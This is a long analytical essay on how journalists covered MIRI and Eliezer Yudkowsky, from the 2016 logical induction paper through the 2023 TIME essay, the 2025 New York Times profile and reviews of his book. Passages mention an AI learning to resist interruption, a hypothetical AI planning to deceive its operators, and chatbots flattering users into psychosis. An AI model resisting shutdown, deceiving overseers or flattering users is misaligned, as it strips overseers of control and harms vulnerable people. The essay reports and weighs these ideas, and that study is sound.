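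Such a reasoner is possible, and the paper contains an algorithm for one. Oscar Cunningham explained how it works in a comment on Yuan's post. The algorithm simulates all the quick traders, combines them into one, and looks for prices at which the combined trader would neither buy nor sell. Such prices exist as long as each trader adjusts its orders smoothly when prices change, and at those prices no trader can exploit the market.

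The same requirement also makes the reasoner learn to estimate its own beliefs accurately and to trust its future beliefs more than its present ones. That trust relates to a problem close to the Löbian obstacle, which MIRI had been working on since 2013. It is a weaker kind of trust, because the reasoner expects to be better informed later but does not prove that a redesigned AI will act well.

MIRI's announcement, *New paper* (2016), also gave an example that a magazine could have used. An AI that learns what people want by watching them might see a chess player make a losing move. To avoid wrongly concluding that the player wanted to lose, the AI needs a model of someone who knows the rules but can't work out everything that follows from them, and logical induction might help provide one.

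Garrabrant and colleagues called their own algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". It uses computing power inefficiently, may take extremely long to reach good probabilities, and can't choose which questions to think about. The philosopher David Corfield, replying to Yuan, thought it left out one of the most interesting parts of the subject, the analogies that make mathematicians confident in a conjecture. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a co-author of the paper, answered that the algorithm would pick up any analogy that a quick method could spell out as matching pairs of statements. The mathematician Mike Shulman doubted that many real analogies could be spelled out this way.

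This was the kind of discussion MIRI had hoped for when it turned to mathematics, but it took place almost entirely among specialists. In its October newsletter, MIRI (2016) cited discussions of the paper on two technical blogs, Shtetl-Optimized and the n-Category Café. No newspaper or magazine article about the paper has come to light. The closest thing to popular coverage is a video, summarised by Summify, from Computerphile, a YouTube channel about computing.

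Reporters did write about technical work on AI safety that year, even though the subject was difficult. Laurent Orseau of DeepMind and Stuart Armstrong of Oxford published a paper on how people could repeatedly interrupt an AI without it learning to resist. More than a hundred media articles mentioned the paper, according to the Future of Humanity Institute's *FHI Annual Review 2016*. Two of DeepMind's co-founders had promoted it on Twitter, and it is easy to understand why a machine should have an off switch. MIRI's idea was harder to explain to the public, MIRI was far less famous, and its policy since 2013 had been to put less effort into publicity.

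## The 2023 Time essay and the airstrike headline

In 2016 Yudkowsky told Horgan that he couldn't see how any law he might reasonably decree would delay AI for very long. On 29 March 2023 he called on governments to stop AI development altogether in a TIME essay, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down* (Yudkowsky, 2023). ChatGPT had been out for four months, and OpenAI had released a more capable model, GPT-4, two weeks earlier. The day after the essay appeared, a reporter quoted it at the White House. The institute's public image had until then come mostly from reporters' profiles, but journalists now worked from Yudkowsky's own words, and many relied on a single clause about an airstrike.

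### What Yudkowsky asked for

Yudkowsky was responding to an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with dangerous technologies. The letter asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Its signers included Musk, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak and the AI researchers Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio. Yudkowsky thought a six-month pause would be better than none, but he didn't sign the letter because he believed it asked for too little. He later said that TIME had given him one day to write his essay.

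Yudkowsky predicted that the most likely result of building a superhumanly smart AI, under anything like current conditions, was that "literally everyone on Earth will die". He allowed that people could in principle survive building one, given precision, preparation and new scientific insights, but he saw no sign that these were coming. He wrote that OpenAI intended to have a future AI do the alignment work and that DeepMind had no plan at all. AI had taken more than sixty years to get from the first ideas to its current abilities, and he thought that making a superhuman system safe could easily take half as long. He argued that people could not learn from a failure, as engineers usually do, because nobody would survive it.

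Yudkowsky's proposal in TIME began with an indefinite, worldwide ban on new large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. Governments would shut down the large clusters of GPUs, the chips that companies use to train AI. They would limit the computing power anyone could use to train a system, and lower that limit over the years as training algorithms became more efficient. They would also track every GPU sold and make international agreements to keep the work from moving abroad.

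Yudkowsky wrote that if intelligence showed a country outside the agreement was building a GPU cluster, participating countries should fear a broken moratorium more than a war and "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He said they should rank preventing extinction by AI above preventing a full nuclear exchange, and that nuclear-armed allies should be "willing to run some risk of nuclear exchange" to reduce the danger from large training runs. The country in his example has not signed the agreement, which makes the proposal more drastic than ordinary treaty enforcement. Several later summaries omitted this detail.

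### The question at the White House

On 30 March, Peter Doocy of Fox News asked the White House press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, whether the administration would regulate AI as the open letter called for. She referred him to a blueprint for an "AI Bill of Rights" from the previous October. According to the White House transcript, *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre* (2023), Doocy then told her that an expert from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had said that without an indefinite pause on AI development, "literally everyone on Earth will die", and asked whether she would agree that this did not sound good.

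Reporters laughed, and so did Jean-Pierre. "It sounds crazy," Doocy said. "But is it?" She repeated that there was a comprehensive process. After a few more exchanges, she thanked him for the drama and moved on. The next reporter asked about Evan Gershkovich, an American journalist Russia had just detained, and introduced this as "a little more serious topic".

Only the last six words of Doocy's quotation came from the essay. Yudkowsky had predicted what would happen if someone built a superhuman AI, but Doocy presented the prediction as what would happen without a pause and dropped the words "most likely". His version was still a fair summary of the essay's conclusion, where Yudkowsky wrote that if people went ahead, everyone would die. Doocy's next question was less faithful to the essay. He asked whether President Biden was worried that AI could become self-aware, although Yudkowsky had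 written that none of the danger depended on whether AIs were conscious.

Doocy didn't mention airstrikes, GPUs or a treaty, so the administration never had to say what it thought of the proposal. Viewers of the clip heard a prediction of doom from an institute they had probably never heard of, but didn't learn what it wanted anyone to do.

Fox News' *White House responds to concerns about AI development* presented Yudkowsky's position more carefully than Doocy had. It named him, quoted his sentence with its conditions and reported that he wanted an "indefinite and worldwide" moratorium, but it also left out the airstrike. Mediaite's *Fox’s Peter Doocy Cracks Up Briefing Room* treated the exchange as comedy about a "looming robot apocalypse".

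In The Independent's *Karine Jean-Pierre laughs as Peter Doocy asks*, Asher (2023) put Doocy's paraphrase inside the quotation marks, so the whole sentence seemed to be the expert's. Just after naming MIRI, Asher also wrote that the White House had seen "the letter from the institute". A reader could easily have concluded that MIRI had written the letter Yudkowsky refused to sign, although Asher credited the Future of Life Institute further down. Both Asher and Mediaite's writer said the Thursday briefing took place on Friday.

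### From "airstrike" to "bomb the data centers"

Journalists who read the essay usually led with the airstrike clause, which Doocy had skipped. The trade publication Data Center Dynamics had the most accurate headline, *Be willing to destroy a rogue data center by airstrike*, which quoted the essay. Business Insider built its story on the phrase "shut it all down" instead. AI Magazine's *Rogue data centres may need to be destroyed* opened with "We may have to bomb rogue data centres to save humanity." This was a reasonable paraphrase, because an airstrike on a building is a bombing and the writer kept the word "rogue", but it was no longer clear that "we" meant governments.

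Futurism put "bomb datacenters" in the article's web address and reported that Yudkowsky wanted to shut AI down "by any means necessary". He had not written that, and his essay was fairly specific about the means he proposed. The writer quoted the airstrike clause correctly and thought that someone who had spent so long on the subject "may be worth a listen".

The largest change was in VICE's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI*. The headline had some basis, since Yudkowsky thought advanced AI would lead to extinction and had ranked preventing extinction above preventing a nuclear exchange. But VICE's writer also claimed that he wanted the world to "threaten to nuke countries" that kept working on the technology, which nothing in the essay supports. Yudkowsky had written about accepting the risk that another country might use nuclear weapons. VICE's writer quoted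 that passage in full a few paragraphs later, so an attentive reader could see that it didn't match the claim.

By 7 April the newsletter company Every had published a primer, *AI Doomsday For People Who Don't Wear Fedoras* (2023), subtitled "Should we bomb the GPU clusters?" The subtitle left out the agreement, the country outside it and the word "rogue". Mike Solana of the technology newsletter Pirate Wires used a mocking order as his title, *Bomb the Data Centers (Smart People Agree)*. In his list of Yudkowsky's demands, governments would "airstrike any country that attempts to build new GPU clusters", which made the target a country instead of a building. Solana also described the essay as an argument that a higher risk of nuclear war was preferable to the release of OpenAI's latest chatbot, but GPT-4 was already on sale and Yudkowsky was writing about later systems.

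Solana also went on to quote the original, as did most of these writers, so anyone who read to the end could check the headline. The headlines still spread further than the quotations, and the bombing appeared again in The New York Times's 2025 profile of Yudkowsky, which the Indian newspaper DT Next reprinted as *DoomsdAI*.

### What Yudkowsky said he meant

On 30 March, Yudkowsky began replying on Twitter to people who accused him of calling for violence. He said he had called for law and had been honest about the consequences of law. He wrote that people who defy a law go to jail, and that an effective treaty may lead to war or to sanctions that starve families. He credited George Orwell and the science fiction writer Robert Heinlein with teaching him to say such things openly. But he distinguished lawful from unlawful force, writing that he thought many local building restrictions were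 wrong but still did not endorse shooting the city councillor who enforced them.

The next day he wrote that he had not suggested using nuclear weapons against anyone, and that the taboo against using them first still made sense to him. The allies would destroy the data centre with conventional weapons, even if its owner had nuclear weapons and threatened to retaliate. He conceded that an alliance would be doing something extraordinary if it announced it would strike a country outside the agreement, because most international agreements bind only the countries that sign them. He cited Israel's 1981 attack on Iraq's unfinished Osirak reactor as a precedent. He did not expect governments to adopt any of this, and wrote, "I expect that we all die."

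Yudkowsky returned to the subject in 2026, after somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at the house of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky (2026) complained that opponents were still quoting him as calling for "bombing datacenters", words he had never used, and he called them liars. The charge is fair against anyone who put the phrase in quotation marks as his, but less fair against a headline writer who chose a shorter word for "airstrike". The shorthand does more damage by leaving out who would do the bombing, since a reader who doesn't know the essay might picture a private attacker rather than a government.

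Solana had warned of this kind of trouble in 2023. He did not think Yudkowsky would arm himself, but he said plenty of crazy people were looking for a reason to act, and ended, "You're going to get someone killed." He also argued that people who truly believed their neighbours were about to kill everyone would be planting bombs, as a few opponents of abortion had done. Since most people who claimed to believe this weren't planting bombs, he doubted that they really did.

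Yudkowsky's answer to this argument is convincing. Believing that something is dangerous gives people a reason for violence only if violence would reduce the danger, and he thought attacks on individuals or companies would not. If one company closed, others would buy its chips, and if one researcher died before making an advance, somebody else would make a different one a few months later. Stopping 5 percent of AI research would not save 5 percent of humanity. Only a worldwide ban could work, and only states can impose one. This doesn't fully answer Solana's warning, because an unstable person may not follow the reasoning. Yudkowsky replied that leaders could ask, and were asking, their followers to stay peaceful but could not succeed every time, and that the possibility of a madman should not determine what people may say about an important danger.

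### The risk of nuclear war

The clarifications didn't answer the objection that an airstrike could start a nuclear war, and Yudkowsky didn't claim they did. VICE's writer thought a strike by the United States or China on the other's territory would begin a war, "full stop", and noted that the Pentagon had just shot down a Chinese balloon. A nuclear exchange between the two countries could kill billions. Solana asked whether anyone should be willing to bomb a nuclear superpower to avert a "speculative apocalypse".

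VICE's example doesn't quite fit Yudkowsky's plan, because he wanted the United States and China on the same side. His own example of a holdout was Russia, which is still a hard case. He thought the allies would have to make their intentions so plain that Russia never built the data centre, because wars often begin when one government misjudges what another will do. But Russia might build it anyway if it thought the AI was harmless or the threat was a bluff. His precedent, Iraq in 1981, doesn't help much here because Iraq had no nuclear weapons. In 2026 he used North Korea as his example and said he doubted it would retaliate, since that would end badly for it. That is plausible for a small, isolated state facing both superpowers, but less plausible for Russia.

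People's answers depend mostly on how likely they think an AI catastrophe is. TIME's September 2023 profile, *Eliezer Yudkowsky*, reported that he saw a 99 percent chance of AI wiping out humanity. Someone who agrees will accept a considerable risk of a war that most people might survive. VICE's writer called existing AI systems "stochastic parrots" with no real mind, thought the danger was imaginary, and so saw only the risk of war. That argument concerned the systems of early 2023, but Yudkowsky was worried about their successors.

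In *AI doomers will doom us*, the blogger Vivek Haldar objected to the policing as well as the airstrikes. He reasoned that because an AI can also run on ordinary processors, inspectors would have to watch all computing, every chip factory and any large use of electricity, and private encryption would have to end. He complained that none of the podcast hosts who interviewed Yudkowsky had asked about this. He preferred the example of the biologists who met at Asilomar in 1975 and agreed on limits to their own genetic research.

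Yudkowsky had written in TIME that many AI researchers expected a catastrophe but kept working because others would go on without them, which is a reason to doubt that they would restrain themselves. In 2026 he answered the point about surveillance by proposing to control only the expensive specialised chips and keep them in a limited number of data centres under international supervision. He compared this to the control of nuclear weapons, which has not required a world dictatorship. For now, this is much less intrusive than what Haldar described. But Yudkowsky's plan assumes that the hardware needed will keep shrinking, so inspectors would have to watch more over time.

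### "An expert from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute"

Doocy's description of Yudkowsky contrasted with earlier profiles. McCullagh had introduced him in 2001 as a self-proclaimed genius with no code, and in 2016 The New York Times Magazine called him "rather grandiose". TIME's contributor note said that he led research at MIRI and was "widely regarded as a founder of the field", and Data Center Dynamics called him a "leading" AI safety researcher. The descriptions by Doocy, TIME and Data Center Dynamics did not mention that, by MIRI's own account in 2020, its main research project had largely failed.

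The best-known critic McCullagh quoted had been anonymous, but reporters could now quote Altman on Yudkowsky's importance. In February 2023 Altman tweeted that Yudkowsky got many people interested in building human-level AI, helped DeepMind find funding and was "critical in the decision to start OpenAI", and that he might one day deserve the Nobel Peace Prize for it. Data Center Dynamics quoted this and added that Yudkowsky had cried all night when OpenAI was founded. The compliment was awkward because Altman was praising him for speeding up a technology Yudkowsky wanted to stop, but it made Yudkowsky hard to dismiss as an onlooker.

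Asher was one of the few to explain what MIRI was. He reported that it had moved to Silicon Valley out of concern that AI could become self-aware or superintelligent and threaten humanity. He also named Thiel and Buterin as past donors. He did not mention that MIRI's founders had set out to build such a machine as fast as they could.

On 30 May, two months after the essay, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, released a one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*. Its signatories agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) listed Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who had both won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. Altman signed too, as did Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, who in 2010 had thought it too early to analyse AI's dangers.

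The statement gave journalists a way to write about extinction without relying on Yudkowsky. It also let them present him as someone who had been saying for twenty years what famous scientists and the heads of AI companies were now saying. But the signatories had agreed to much less than he asked for. They ranked the danger of AI alongside that of nuclear war, while he had ranked it higher, and they endorsed neither a halt nor his near-certainty of extinction. Reporters had also begun to describe him differently before the statement. In March, after ChatGPT had made the subject news, they were already calling him an "expert" and a "leading researcher".

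Eleven days after the statement, the New York Times presented Yudkowsky as a forerunner. A LessWrong member who thought the article was good quoted its paragraph on him in *EY in the New York Times* (2023). According to the Times, "a young writer named Eliezer Yudkowsky" had begun warning in the early 2000s that AI could destroy humanity, and his posts "spawned a community of believers". This description was much kinder than the newspaper's magazine had been in 2016. Reporters had used religious words like "believers" since the Summits, although by 2023 the belief had spread well beyond his followers.

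TIME's profile that September best shows the mixture of old and new in the coverage. It opens with a selfie of Altman, Yudkowsky and the musician Grimes, and treats Altman and Yudkowsky as opponents of comparable standing. The writer gives half a sentence to the old facts about Yudkowsky's schooling, and correctly states that he attended neither high school nor college. Alignment is described as preventing "Terminator-like scenarios", a reference to the film from which Harper's had taken a title. According to the profile, Yudkowsky had "admitted defeat" in 2022 and put the chance of survival at zero. He expected to be "a tiny voice shouting into the void", but found on a cryptocurrency podcast in February 2023 that people would listen.

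The profile also has the mildest version of the airstrike proposal, in which multinational agreements would allow governments to destroy a data centre "in the case of violations". This is more conventional than the proposal in the essay TIME had published, which also covered countries that hadn't signed an agreement. The profile omits the institute's mathematical work of the previous decade, which Harper's had at least mentioned.

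Older portrayals of Yudkowsky also persisted. VICE's writer called his reaction to Roko's basilisk his "previous claim to fame" and used it to suggest that he was easily frightened by his own imagination. Futurism repeated Bloomberg's label for him, "doomer". In September 2025, while MIRI was campaigning for the halt he had demanded, Michigan Public used the same word in the headline of a story about Soares, *As AI advances, doomers warn the superintelligence apocalypse is nigh* (2025). In the caption under the story's first photograph, Michigan Public noted that the chief executive of Anthropic, a leading AI company, had signed the 2023 statement on extinction.

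## The New York Times, 2025: "A.I.'s Prophet of Doom Wants to Shut It All Down"

After the TIME essay, most journalists worked from Yudkowsky's writing, but Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at The New York Times, met him several times for a profile, *A.I.’s Prophet of Doom Wants to Shut It All Down* (2025). It appeared on 12 September, a few days before *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* went on sale. Yudkowsky was also a guest that day on Roose's podcast, Hard Fork, in the episode *Are We Past Peak iPhone? + Eliezer Yudkowsky on A.I. Doom* (2025).

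Roose begins with his first meeting with Yudkowsky, who told him there was a 99.5 percent chance that AI would kill him. "I didn't take it personally," Roose writes. He treats Yudkowsky as an important figure in the history of AI but disagrees with his more extreme conclusions.

The Indian newspaper DT Next changed some of the wording when it reprinted the article. In The New York Times, Yudkowsky says "Yep" twice as he grants that AI could be useful, but the reprint has him say "Yes" once and merges two of his sentences. Other quotations in the reprint may also differ by a word or two.

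### Altman, DeepMind and Harry Potter

Roose acknowledges that some dismiss Yudkowsky as an extremist or a crank. He responds with evidence of Yudkowsky's influence, beginning with praise from Altman, who had called him "critical" to the founding of OpenAI and thought he might one day earn the Nobel Peace Prize.

The first remark comes from a tweet Altman posted on 3 February 2023, which the newsletter Smoking Robot (2023) quoted more fully. It begins, "eliezer has IMO done more to accelerate AGI [artificial general intelligence] than anyone else." The newsletter's writer thought Altman was taunting Yudkowsky in response to his having more or less blamed Altman and his contemporaries for the coming end of the human race. That reading is plausible, but Roose left out the first sentence, so a remark that was at least partly a taunt looks like a plain tribute in his article.

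Roose also gives Yudkowsky some credit for Google's success in AI, because in 2010 he introduced the founders of DeepMind to Thiel. Konstantinou tells the story in more detail in *Move Fast and Kill All Humans*. Shane Legg, one of the founders, first took superintelligence seriously after hearing a talk by Yudkowsky. Legg and his co-founder Hassabis both spoke at the 2010 Singularity Summit, and Yudkowsky introduced them to Thiel at a cocktail party in Thiel's townhouse. Thiel invested $2.25 million and became DeepMind's first major backer. Google later bought the company for somewhere between $400 million and $650 million.

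The introduction probably did more for AI than any talk at the Summit. In his tweet, Altman recalls that AGI was then "extremely outside the overton window", which offers some support for Roose's claim. DeepMind might still have found another investor. In *How Peter Thiel’s Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution*, Hagey (2025) also describes conversations between Thiel and Altman about DeepMind's progress, and argues that the ties among the three men helped to shape OpenAI.

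Other writers used the same credentials. A month after the profile, *The end is nigh* (Ball, 2025), a hostile review of the book, cited both the DeepMind introduction and Altman's word "critical" to explain why Yudkowsky was "not most people". *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology* (Farrell, 2025) had already called him someone "who Sam Altman thinks deserves a Nobel Prize", omitting the "might" and "Peace" that Roose included.

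Roose's third piece of evidence is that he routinely meets employees of top AI companies who tell him, "somewhat sheepishly", that *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* inspired their choice of career. Ten years after Harper's described a student who wanted his copy signed, some of the story's readers worked at the companies Yudkowsky wanted to shut down. Roose adds that nothing they did slowed AI or eased Yudkowsky's fears.

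All this shows that powerful people listened to Yudkowsky, not that he is right. Roose quotes no independent scientist on the argument and supplies the objections himself. His explanation of the argument is short but mostly sound. He says that intelligence and benevolence are separate traits, so an AI would not become kinder as it became cleverer. He is vaguer about "instrumental convergence", which he describes as the idea that a powerful AI pursuing a goal might adopt strategies that harm people. This leaves out the convergence, which is the claim that an AI with almost any goal would have reason to gain power.

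Roose says little about MIRI itself. He calls Yudkowsky its founder without mentioning his co-founders, Brian and Sabine Atkins, and describes it as a nonprofit that "studies risks", though it had ranked research below policy and communications since January 2024. He does not mention its mathematical work or the failure of its main research project.

### A doomsday preacher in a newsboy cap

Roose praises Yudkowsky but often reminds readers that he is strange. Near the beginning, he calls him "Silicon Valley's version of a doomsday preacher". He describes Rationalism as a loosely organised movement, "or a religion, depending on whom you ask". Coverage of the Summits had used similar religious language, and the headline revived it. By December, Lawfare wrote that The New York Times had named Yudkowsky "AI's prophet of doom".

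Roose says Yudkowsky can be arrogant and abrasive, and that some of his followers wish he were a more polished spokesperson. Ben Goertzel, whose Webmind project Yudkowsky had once hoped to use as a test case, remembers him as a teenager who seemed to believe he was the only person on the planet smart enough to create AGI. This matches what Yudkowsky wrote about himself in those years.

Roose is kinder than earlier reporters about Yudkowsky's schooling, though. He writes that Yudkowsky left school after eighth grade because of chronic health problems. McCullagh said in 2001 that Yudkowsky skipped school because unfriendly AI might arrive at any moment. Both reasons could be true, but illness makes him sound much less eccentric.

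The fiction has the opposite effect. Roose mentions a 1.8-million-word Dungeons & Dragons story that has a sadomasochistic theme and contains Yudkowsky's views on decision theory. It is a good joke about his long-windedness, but the article mentions decision theory, which MIRI studied for years, only as part of this erotic fan fiction.

Yudkowsky knew that such details could distract readers. He had complained in 2001 that Wired News wrote too much about him, and he at first refused to let Roose profile him, arguing that rational people should care about ideas and not personalities. He gave in partly because he hoped that describing his fears might win people over to his cause.

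According to DT Next, Yudkowsky had also changed his appearance for the book tour, trimming a beard of "rabbinical length" and replacing his golden top hat with a muted newsboy cap, which he drily attributed to "observer feedback". Several months before publication, a fan suggested that he withdraw a self-published erotic fantasy novel from Amazon in case it put off readers of the new book. He did, but grumbled to Roose that it was not "all that horny, by my standards". His prose also needed editing. Soares joked that Yudkowsky had written 300 percent of the book and he himself "another negative 200%".

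These efforts partly failed once Roose described them. Readers who would have seen only a man in a cap learned about the gold hat, and some learned of the novel for the first time by reading that its author had hidden it. Roose can hardly be blamed, since a campaign to make Yudkowsky presentable is newsworthy. But he introduces Gretta Duleba, whom Yudkowsky began dating in 2023, only as a relationship therapist, and omits the more useful detail that she had written the 2024 communications strategy in which MIRI hoped to find another spokesperson.

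Yudkowsky did not soften his message when he changed how he dressed. Albergotti (2025), in *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast*, a Semafor interview published the same day as the profile, quoted him as saying that people have a long history of not wanting to sound alarmist. He granted that some readers might be put off, but thought somebody had to say what was happening.

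### What "Death with Dignity" meant

Roose's least accurate passage is about a post Yudkowsky published on LessWrong on 1 April 2022, with a title announcing that MIRI had adopted a "Death with Dignity" strategy. Roose writes that Yudkowsky declared that humanity was doomed and that he would help people accept their fate instead of continuing a losing battle to align AI with human values. Roose notes that some readers took the post for an April Fools' joke.

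The article correctly quotes the post's bleak opening, where Yudkowsky wrote that humanity was obviously not going to solve the alignment problem, "or even try very hard", and called survival unattainable. But the post is written as questions and answers, and Yudkowsky replies "Don't be ridiculous" to the first question, which is whether dying with dignity means accepting certain death and giving up a hopeless fight.

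Yudkowsky defined dignity by the logarithm of the odds of survival, where the odds are the chance of surviving divided by the chance of dying. With logarithms to base 2, each doubling of the odds adds one unit, or bit. Going from even odds to two to one adds a bit and raises the chance of survival from 50 percent to about 67 percent. Going from one in a million to two in a million also adds about one bit, although the chance has barely moved. Someone thinking in percentages would see no point in the second improvement, which he described as going from "0% to 0%", but someone counting bits could still see progress and keep working.

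Counting this way doesn't make the two improvements equally valuable. The first would save far more lives on average, and Yudkowsky said he had fought hardest when he thought the chances were around 50 percent. The scale was meant to keep people motivated without requiring them to believe in success. If his pessimism turned out to be wrong somewhere, people who had kept doing careful work could take advantage of it. He thought such luck unlikely, and warned against plans that depended on a particular miracle.

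Roose's misreading was partly understandable, because a reader who stopped after the summary would have got much the same impression. Yudkowsky also wrote that he was taking time off and trying "a little less hard", and he ended with a teasing exchange about whether the whole post was a joke. LessWrong members argued over what "0%" meant, and one of the most prominent replies said that the attitude amounted to giving up. Jeffrey Ladish understood the purpose better. In *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, he took the post's aim to be maximising the log odds of survival, but objected that the phrase about dying with dignity sounded too depressing to help anyone do it.

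Roose also presented the post as a change of course by the whole institute. Soon after the post appeared, a colleague at MIRI explained, in a comment that Yudkowsky and Soares endorsed, that the title was one of the jokes. MIRI had not given up on reducing the danger, and it didn't require its staff to share Yudkowsky's outlook. In a survey a year earlier, five of its researchers had put the chance of a very bad outcome at between 66 and 98 percent. Roose was right that Yudkowsky had turned away from alignment research around this time, since neither he nor Soares knew of a direction that seemed worth their own effort, but Yudkowsky had not turned to consoling people about their deaths instead.

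### The objections and the answers

Roose asked whether progress in mechanistic interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI models, might give people better ways to control them. Yudkowsky answered that nothing in the past 25 years had invalidated the underlying theories. He compared the question to asking a physicist whether recent discoveries had changed his mind about rocks falling off cliffs.

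This doesn't answer the objection. Theories about superintelligence have nothing like the experimental support that gravity has, and a new tool could make AI safer without refuting any of them. Yudkowsky had given a much better answer in the 2022 post, where he imagined researchers detecting signs that an AI might be planning to deceive its operators. Managers would ask what to do, and nobody would know, because knowing that a system may be dangerous doesn't tell anyone how to build a safe one. They would probably carry on, since the warning would be uncertain and competitors would be close behind. This argument could be wrong if interpretability helps researchers fix problems as well as detect them, but it addresses what Roose asked.

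When Roose raised job losses and users who become delusional while talking to chatbots, Yudkowsky agreed that some of these harms were real but would not make them his priority. He said that would be like telling Leo Szilard, the physicist who conceived the nuclear chain reaction, to spend all his time on the Radium Girls, factory workers in the 1920s who were poisoned by the luminous paint they used on watch dials. The comparison is a good defence of how Yudkowsky spends his own time, because different people can work on different dangers. But it can't persuade anyone who doubts that superintelligence is coming, because it assumes that danger is as real as the atomic bomb turned out to be.

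Yudkowsky replied most clearly when Roose asked about the benefits that would be lost. He accepted that AI could be a great tutor and help discover drugs, then asked whether that was worth "exterminating all life on Earth". For someone who puts the chance of extinction at 99.5 percent, this settles the matter, but Roose puts his own p(doom) between 5 and 10 percent. He calls the figure "vibes-based" and says it makes him a tame moderate by comparison. He would have to weigh delayed cures against a smaller danger, which he doesn't attempt in the article. Still, few people would call themselves moderate about a new drug or reactor if they gave it a 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe.

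Yudkowsky was also impatient with estimates of the probability that everyone will die. He told Roose that people now exchange them as they once exchanged predictions of when AI would arrive, and that they should "stop making up these numbers". The profile opens with a number of Yudkowsky's own, and Roose could have asked him where it came from.

Roose asked whether Yudkowsky worried that followers might attack people, go on hunger strike or do something else extreme. Yudkowsky said that humanity was more likely to die of doing too little than too much, and that it would be foolish to avoid discussing a threat to all life because somebody might twist the words and do something stupid. He was defending speaking openly, but he didn't say whether he was worried. He had been more forthcoming in 2022, when he wrote that no extreme, unethical act would really save the world. When his imaginary questioner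 said that some of his fans didn't seem safe to be around, he admitted that he had failed to teach them what he knew.

Roose made his last objection in his own voice, without printing a reply. He saw "essentially no chance" of stopping AI through treaties and controls on chips as strict as those on nuclear weapons. The Trump administration wanted faster progress, and hundreds of millions of people were using ChatGPT and similar products without seeing any clear sign of disaster. These were strong reasons in September 2025 to expect the campaign to fail, though they have no bearing on whether the danger is real. MIRI's own leaders had also said that success was very unlikely. Roose conceded that AI companies still didn't really understand how their models worked or how to control them, and thought that Yudkowsky and Soares perhaps deserved some credit for "putting their cards on the table".

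## Reviews and features on "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"

Roose's profile came at the start of a publicity campaign that MIRI had been preparing for about eighteen months. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* gave journalists a short, edited statement of the institute's whole argument, which few of them had had before, but many of their reviews still focused on Yudkowsky himself.

### How MIRI sold the book

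In May 2025, Soares announced the book in *Eliezer and I wrote a book*, describing it as about 60,000 words long and written for a broad audience. He noted that, unlike much of what he and Yudkowsky had written, it had a professional publisher. Little, Brown released it in the United States on 16 September, and the British edition followed two days later.

The campaign concentrated on the first week. In *"If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" release day!* (2025), MIRI told supporters that bestseller lists count preorders together with first-week sales, and suggested buying a few copies as Christmas presents. MIRI also asked for reviews on Amazon and Goodreads, published discussion questions and offered to help reading groups, possibly with free copies. Scott Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, carried an announcement from the book's team with a link for preorders. In a newsletter titled *If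 Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, MIRI invited readers to compete to design the advertisements.

The book reached number 7 on The New York Times list for combined print and electronic nonfiction and number 8 for hardcover nonfiction, as a supporter reported in *IABIED is on the NYT bestseller list*. Six months later, MIRI (2026) told its supporters that without them the book might never have made the list. The ranking therefore partly reflects how well MIRI organised people who already agreed with it, and is a poor guide to how many other people bought the book. In its year-end appeal for donations, MIRI (2025) gave the ranking but no sales figure, and said that producing and promoting the book had cost far more than it had brought in.

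The book drew endorsements from well outside the institute's usual circle, including from the economist Ben Bernanke, the biologist George Church, the computer security expert Bruce Schneier and Jack Shanahan, a retired general who had run the Pentagon's AI centre. MIRI's *New endorsements for If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* described an earlier assumption that far fewer people would publicly endorse a book with so blunt a title than privately found the threat credible, and suggested that the gap might be smaller.

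Some of the praise was guarded. Bengio called the book's scenario thought-provoking and said exploring such possibilities helps reveal risks. Buterin, a past donor, recommended it to people who wanted to understand why many consider superintelligent AI uniquely risky. Neither wrote that he expected everyone to die. Fiona Hill, a former White House security official, went further, calling the analysis chilling and the book serious "in every respect".

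One or both authors also talked to Ezra Klein, Sam Harris, the YouTube educator Hank Green and Steve Bannon, and MIRI reported that their appearances had drawn millions of views. The Atlantic printed an edited excerpt from the second chapter. MIRI put a long supplement online, with answers to objections and an annotated draft treaty to halt the race to superintelligence.

### Whether the argument holds

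The book's central phrase about present AI is "grown, not crafted". Sigal Samuel's *The AI doomers are not making an argument. They're selling a worldview* (2025), an essay for Vox, explains the phrase by contrasting AI with a television, whose makers understand the parts and how they fit together. A company that trains a language model feeds it text until it can predict the next word, and the result is a mass of numbers that nobody knows how to interpret. Samuel's example of the danger was chatbots that had flattered some users into psychosis. Nobody trained them to do this, and ChatGPT will answer, when asked, that it shouldn't. An AI can evidently describe good behaviour without behaving well, and Yudkowsky and Soares think this gap would be fatal in a superintelligence.

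The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* opened by saying that the only question that mattered was whether the book was correct. Few reviewers kept to that question, and those who tried to answer it disagreed. In New Scientist, Jacob Aron called the case "superficially appealing but fatally flawed". Someone posted his verdict in the prediction market *Will Yudkowsky and Soares' book get on the NYT bestseller list*. A participant there worried that if Yudkowsky and Soares couldn't persuade another critic, Stephen Marche, they might also fail to persuade sceptics who had more power.

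In The Spectator, Ball credited the book with deftly explaining how current models work and why nobody fully understands them. It then argued that a much more advanced AI could easily kill everyone, but he thought it skipped over how current models would lead to such an AI, why every safeguard would fail along the way, and why the AI would necessarily kill people. The book answers the last objection by arguing that an AI with almost any goal could use the resources that people depend on. His objection about safeguards is harder to answer, because the title's claim requires all of them to fail, and flattering chatbots show only that some do.

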